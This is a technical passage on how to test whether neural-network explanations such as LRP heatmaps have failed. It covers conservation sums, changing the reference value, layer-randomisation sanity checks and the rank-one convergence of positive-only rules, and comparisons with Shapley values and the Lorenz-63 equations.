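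The repairs for simpler networks only partly carry over to transformers. Restructuring requires a ReLU layer just before the linear output, but language models such as LLaMA have a normalisation layer there. Retraining and range experts need only hidden activations, so one could try them on a transformer. As in simpler networks, their new top layers would have to separate small differences from the general level, but the attention weights would also change from one input to the next.

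## How can one tell whether an explanation has failed?

A failed explanation can look as convincing as a good one, with a clear heatmap and scores that add up. Several checks can expose the failure, and they range from a single addition to a comparison with an independent answer, which may be available only for a small problem. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because an explanation that fails one needs no further testing.

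### Adding up the scores

The scores of the input features should add up to f(x) − ỹ. In the auction with bids of $1,100 and $900 and a reference value of $1,000, this difference is $100. Plain LRP scores of $650 and $450 add up to $1,100, so they explain the whole price rather than the seller's profit.

The sum should leave out the biases, because including the −1,000 dollars that belong to the output bias would make the plain LRP scores pass the check. The check also detects when a large ε has absorbed relevance or software has counted the same relevance twice.

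A correct sum is still weak evidence. With thirteen features, it gives only one equation for thirteen unknown scores. Unless the scores add up to zero, multiplying them all by (f(x) − ỹ) / Σ_i R_i makes the sum correct. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that scaling lets any explanation method satisfy conservation, and add that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each variable contributed. In the auction, rescaling gives the misleading scores of 59 and 41.

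It also helps to compare the sum of the scores with the sum of their absolute values. On the restructured auction network, the basic rule with biases ignored gave scores of 302.5 and −202.5, which sum to 100, while their absolute values sum to 505. A ratio of about five between the two sums can come from real opposing effects or from a small denominator that has inflated the scores, so it is only a reason to look further.

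### Changing the reference value

Next, one can compute the explanation for two reference values and see whether its pattern changes or only its size. The cosine similarity separates the two:

cos(R, R′) = Σ_i R_i R′_i / (√(Σ_i R_i²) · √(Σ_i R′_i²))

It equals 1 if one set of scores is a positive multiple of the other. The table shows it for the auction, with a very large γ for the LRP methods. All four methods give scores of 650 and 450 at a reference value of zero, so the last column compares those scores with each method's scores at 1,000 dollars.

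| Method | Scores for a reference value of 1,000 | Sum | Similarity to the scores for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled LRP | 59 and 41 | 100 | 1.00 |
| LRP minus 500 each | 150 and −50 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Restructured LRP with flooding | 77.5 and 22.5 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Clipped Shapley value | 100 and 0 | 100 | 0.82 |

Rescaled LRP passes the first check and fails this one, and two reference values are enough to find out.

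However, an explanation can still be wrong if its pattern changes. Subtracting 500 from each score changes the pattern more than any other method in the table, but its results are the furthest from the Shapley values. An unchanged pattern can also be correct, because if bidder 2 had offered nothing, bidder 1 would deserve all the credit at every reference value. The check therefore works best on a few dozen varied inputs. If the similarity is 1 for all of them, the method is almost certainly ignoring the reference value.

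In an example from the Friedman data, Letzgus and colleagues show that the Shapley values of the features changed relative to each other as the reference value rose. Retraining and restructuring reproduced these changes better than rescaling did, especially for the most important features.

### Randomising the upper layers

An explanation of an output should also depend on the layers that compute that output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues test this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. They randomise a single layer, or one layer after another until no trained weights remain, and compare the explanations before and after. If the output changes and the heatmap doesn't, the heatmap can't be explaining the output. In a companion test, they train a second network on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not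 sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

The best-known failures were guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two other ways of producing heatmaps. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that most forms of LRP also fail, and explained why.

Each step of the positive-only rule multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix. Column k holds the fractions of neuron k's relevance that go to the neurons below. No fraction is negative, and without biases each column adds up to 1. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices:

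R_input = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_n R_output

An invented network has two neurons, A and B, in every layer. Each neuron passes three quarters of its relevance to the neuron with the same letter in the layer below and a quarter to the other. The second and third columns of the table show how much relevance reaches the lowest A, depending on where it started. The last two columns repeat the calculation with fractions of 1.5 and −0.5, which the basic rule could produce.

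| Layers | Started at A | Started at B | Started at A, mixed signs | Started at B, mixed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 150% | −50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 250% | −150% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 1,650% | −1,550% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 49.95% | 51,250% | −51,150% |

With positive fractions, ten layers erase almost all information about where the relevance started. If the fractions have mixed signs, the difference between starting points survives but grows until the scores are useless. The example is extreme because it repeats one matrix, but it shows the trade-off between losing information and amplifying noise.

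Sixt and colleagues prove the general version. The columns of the first matrix have no negative entries, so they span a cone of directions. Multiplying by another such matrix replaces them with mixtures of themselves, which must lie inside that cone. The largest angle between any two columns therefore can't grow, so its cosine can only rise or stay the same. As it can't exceed 1, it approaches some limit. If the limit were below 1, the cosine would have to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, which is impossible. In the end all columns point the same way, and the product has the form

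C = c γᵀ, so that C v = (γᵀ v) c for every v

A matrix of this form has rank one, so the heatmap is the same pattern c multiplied by a single number, whatever relevance v enters at the top.

The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit as the chain gets longer. This limit must not contain a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Two columns are at right angles when their neurons share no inputs. Distant neurons in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so the convergence happens first within each part of the image and only slowly across the whole image.

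### How quickly real networks converge

The theorem is about infinitely long products, so Sixt and colleagues measured how much convergence occurs in networks of finite depth. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer image classifier, using 200 photographs. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors, passed these back and compared the results by cosine similarity. For every rule except the basic one, the similarity reached at least 0.99 at some lower layer, though α = 5 with β = 4 converged less on VGG-16. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. In simulations, products of positive matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes became indistinguishable from rank one after seven multiplications.

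The explanations behaved as the theorem predicts. In a photograph showing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Across the test images, the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) very close to 1. Methods that don't converge scored between 0.4 and 0.8. When the researchers randomised the layers from the top down, the heatmaps of the converging methods stayed similar even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Sometimes the whole map changed sign, which fits the formula because γᵀv can turn negative while c stays the same.

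The basic rule doesn't converge because it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, doesn't converge either, because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it converged. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converges. Raising the values to 5 and 4 weakens the convergence on VGG-16 but makes the heatmaps noisier. The experiments didn't include the gamma rule, which approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows and presumably converges when γ is large.

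### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, warn against using such tests to rank explanation methods. LRP and guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods when the researchers randomised the model, but clearly better when they blurred relevant parts of the image and tracked the class score. A method that is insensitive to the model shouldn't be so good at finding what the model uses.

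One reason they give is that noise gets the best marks. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they seem to have changed completely. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods pass.

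They also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when a model's top layers are randomised. In a model g(φ(x)), this changes the top layers g but leaves the lower layers φ intact. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so the pixel's relevance score should remain zero. In one VGG-16 example, the surface of a lake was irrelevant before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry so much of the signal that the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones after a layer near the top was randomised, so an explanation that changed completely would be wrong.

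Binder and colleagues also collect other researchers' objections. The original experiments discarded the signs of the scores, and integrated gradients pass once the signs are included. The same method can do well or badly depending on the model and task.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, but they don't resolve the convergence problem. The theorem doesn't involve SSIM, and the heatmaps for the cat and the dog came from one intact network. Lower layers ignore the background, which explains why it stays pale in both heatmaps, but not why the cat and the dog get the same scores whichever animal's class is being explained. The two sets of results are also easier to reconcile than they seem. Sixt and colleagues point out that most photographs in the standard collections show a single object. A heatmap that always outlines the object would do well in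 tests that cover the parts of the photograph it marks brightest, even if it ignored the class.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as only one of several diagnostics for a new variant called SplitLRP. It randomises the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and reports SSIM values of about 0.45 to 0.56. In one comparison, only SSIM detected the change, which is a reason to use more than one similarity measure.

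### What convergence means for repairs in the last layers

Restructuring changes how relevance is distributed near the output, as do the forms of retraining and range experts that leave the lower layers unchanged. Relevance must still pass through those layers to reach the inputs, and the convergence result suggests that positive-only rules may lose the new distribution on the way. This is an inference, since Sixt and colleagues didn't test explanations with a reference value.

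Suppose a repair to the invented network correctly changes the relevance of two upper neurons from 59 and 41 dollars to 100 and 0. After five layers that each split relevance into three quarters and one quarter, the input scores are 50.3 and 49.7 dollars without the repair and 51.6 and 48.4 with it. The sum and the repaired layer both look right, but the user sees almost the same explanation as before.

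Practitioners usually apply positive-only rules just to the convolutional layers, which helps somewhat. Sixt and colleagues tested this combination, with the basic rule in the dense layers near the output. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers changed mainly how bright each region of the heatmap was, while the fine detail within a region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, where an averaging layer sends the same relevance to every location, the combination didn't prevent the convergence.

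Letzgus and colleagues used a similar combination on VGG-16 for their face-age heatmaps. These heatmaps can still show coarse changes, such as the shift of relevance from a baby's eyes to its hat as the reference age rose. They probably can't show finer differences, such as which wrinkles around an eye matter at 80 but not at 40. The team's benchmark against Shapley values couldn't have revealed this loss of detail, because its networks had only one layer of weights below the rewritten one.

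A user can look for the loss directly by repeating the second check at two depths. If the relevance pattern at the rewritten layer changes with the reference value but the heatmap doesn't, the layers in between have erased the difference. Using the basic rule or a small γ in those layers should preserve more of it, but with more noise.

### Replacing features with values from real cases

The checks so far compare explanations with each other. One can also compare an explanation with the model's behaviour by copying feature values into the input from real cases whose output is near ỹ and observing how the output changes. The area between the curves, which earlier showed the benefit of range experts, then gives a score for the ranking of the features.

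That score ignores the amounts, so it is the same for 59 and 41 as for the correct 100 and 0. Comparing the amounts directly is more informative. Suppose the seller's records contain two auctions that ended at 1,000 dollars.

| Bids in the earlier auction | Price after copying only bidder 1's bid | Price after copying only bidder 2's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 950 and 1,000 | 950 | 1,100 |

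Copying bidder 2's bid changes nothing in either case, so a score of 41 dollars is hard to defend. An explanation's scores needn't match these amounts exactly, though, because copying bidder 1's bid from the second auction lowers the price by 150 dollars, but copying both bids lowers it by only 100.

Even when each copied value is real, combining them can produce an unrealistic example, such as a house with the floor area of a mansion and the single room of a studio flat. Higgs and colleagues consider this a serious problem for weather models, where physical balances link the variables. They suggest replacing whole groups of related variables at once. They also question a common robustness test that penalizes explanations that change a lot after a small change in the input. Near a tipping point, a small change can have a large effect, in which case a stable explanation would be wrong.

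Some researchers retrain the model from scratch after removing features, so that it can adapt to their absence. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't seem to detect the failure described above. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking in that test, although only guided backpropagation ignores the upper layers. In the air pollution study, the retrained network kept its accuracy on the inputs that LRP had selected, but Higgs and colleagues note that this doesn't confirm the scores if the selected inputs are correlated with the discarded ones.

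### Comparing with Shapley values on a small problem

A user can check the size of every LRP score against exact Shapley values, but computing these values is practical only for small inputs. For larger inputs, the user can group the features. Dividing a photograph into 15 regions requires 32,768 evaluations per prediction, which is slow but feasible for a few examples. The user can then add up the LRP scores within each region and compare the total with the region's Shapley value. Both methods must explain the same difference in output, whether the user clips the function or chooses a reference point.

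Shapley values are a useful standard for checking LRP because they don't depend on the hidden layers as LRP does. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) applied the randomisation test to methods of this family, using a wine-quality network and three image classifiers, and reports that they reliably pass. It also computed the unchanged model's explanations twice to measure how much random sampling alone changes them. Anyone who approximates Shapley values should do the same before blaming a discrepancy on LRP.

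A rule could score well on a shallow test network and still fail on the deeper network being explained, because convergence gets worse with depth. The test network should at least have a similar depth and use the same rules.

For large networks, one can instead construct a case where part of the correct explanation is known. Rao and colleagues did this with their grid of four disconnected photographs, where three of the four scores must be zero. They put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the model uses it. They found that LRP can outperform all the other methods they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters.

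### Checking against known equations

Occasionally the modelled system has known equations, and these supply a standard that owes nothing to the network. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, in which three numbers change over time as follows:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny difference can decide which lobe comes next. The researchers trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. On new data it reached an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

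Higgs and colleagues used only the equations to calculate how much each forecast value responds to each starting value. These slopes are the reference for sensitivity methods. The slopes multiplied by the starting values are the reference for gradient times input and LRP. The reference for integrated gradients and the Shapley value is the slopes averaged along a path from a chosen baseline, multiplied by the distance from that baseline. When Higgs and colleagues correlated the methods with each other, the methods fell into the same three groups, and each group agreed best with its own reference.

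The choice of reference made a large difference. The sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference for all methods except the positive-only rule, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. Someone who judged LRP by a reference meant for sensitivities would therefore reject a good explanation. The signs of the scores were less informative because the equations largely fix them. They agreed with the matching reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with the others in 65% to 76%.

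Among the LRP rules, the gamma and epsilon rules both had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for the positive-only rule. When signs were ignored, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. Higgs and colleagues therefore advise against the positive-only rule for regression when the sign of an effect matters.

For six of the seven methods, the explanations agreed best with their references where the system responds much more strongly in one direction than in others, as it does near the crossing. Surprisingly, the network's forecasts were slightly worse there than inside the lobes, where the explanations agreed least. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow so slowly inside the lobes that a network can forecast well without having learned the right slopes. Forecast error was only weakly related to how uneven the system's response was, with a rank correlation of 0.23.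 The pattern may also be partly geometric, because where one direction dominates, getting that direction right is enough for close agreement.

An explanation can also disagree with the equations without having failed. The equations describe the physical system, but LRP explains the network, so a faithful explanation of a network that has learned the wrong slopes should disagree with them. Comparing the network's own gradient with the equations can distinguish a faulty network from a faulty explanation. If the gradient is wrong too, the error is in the network. If the gradient is right but the LRP scores are wrong, the propagation rule is the more likely cause.
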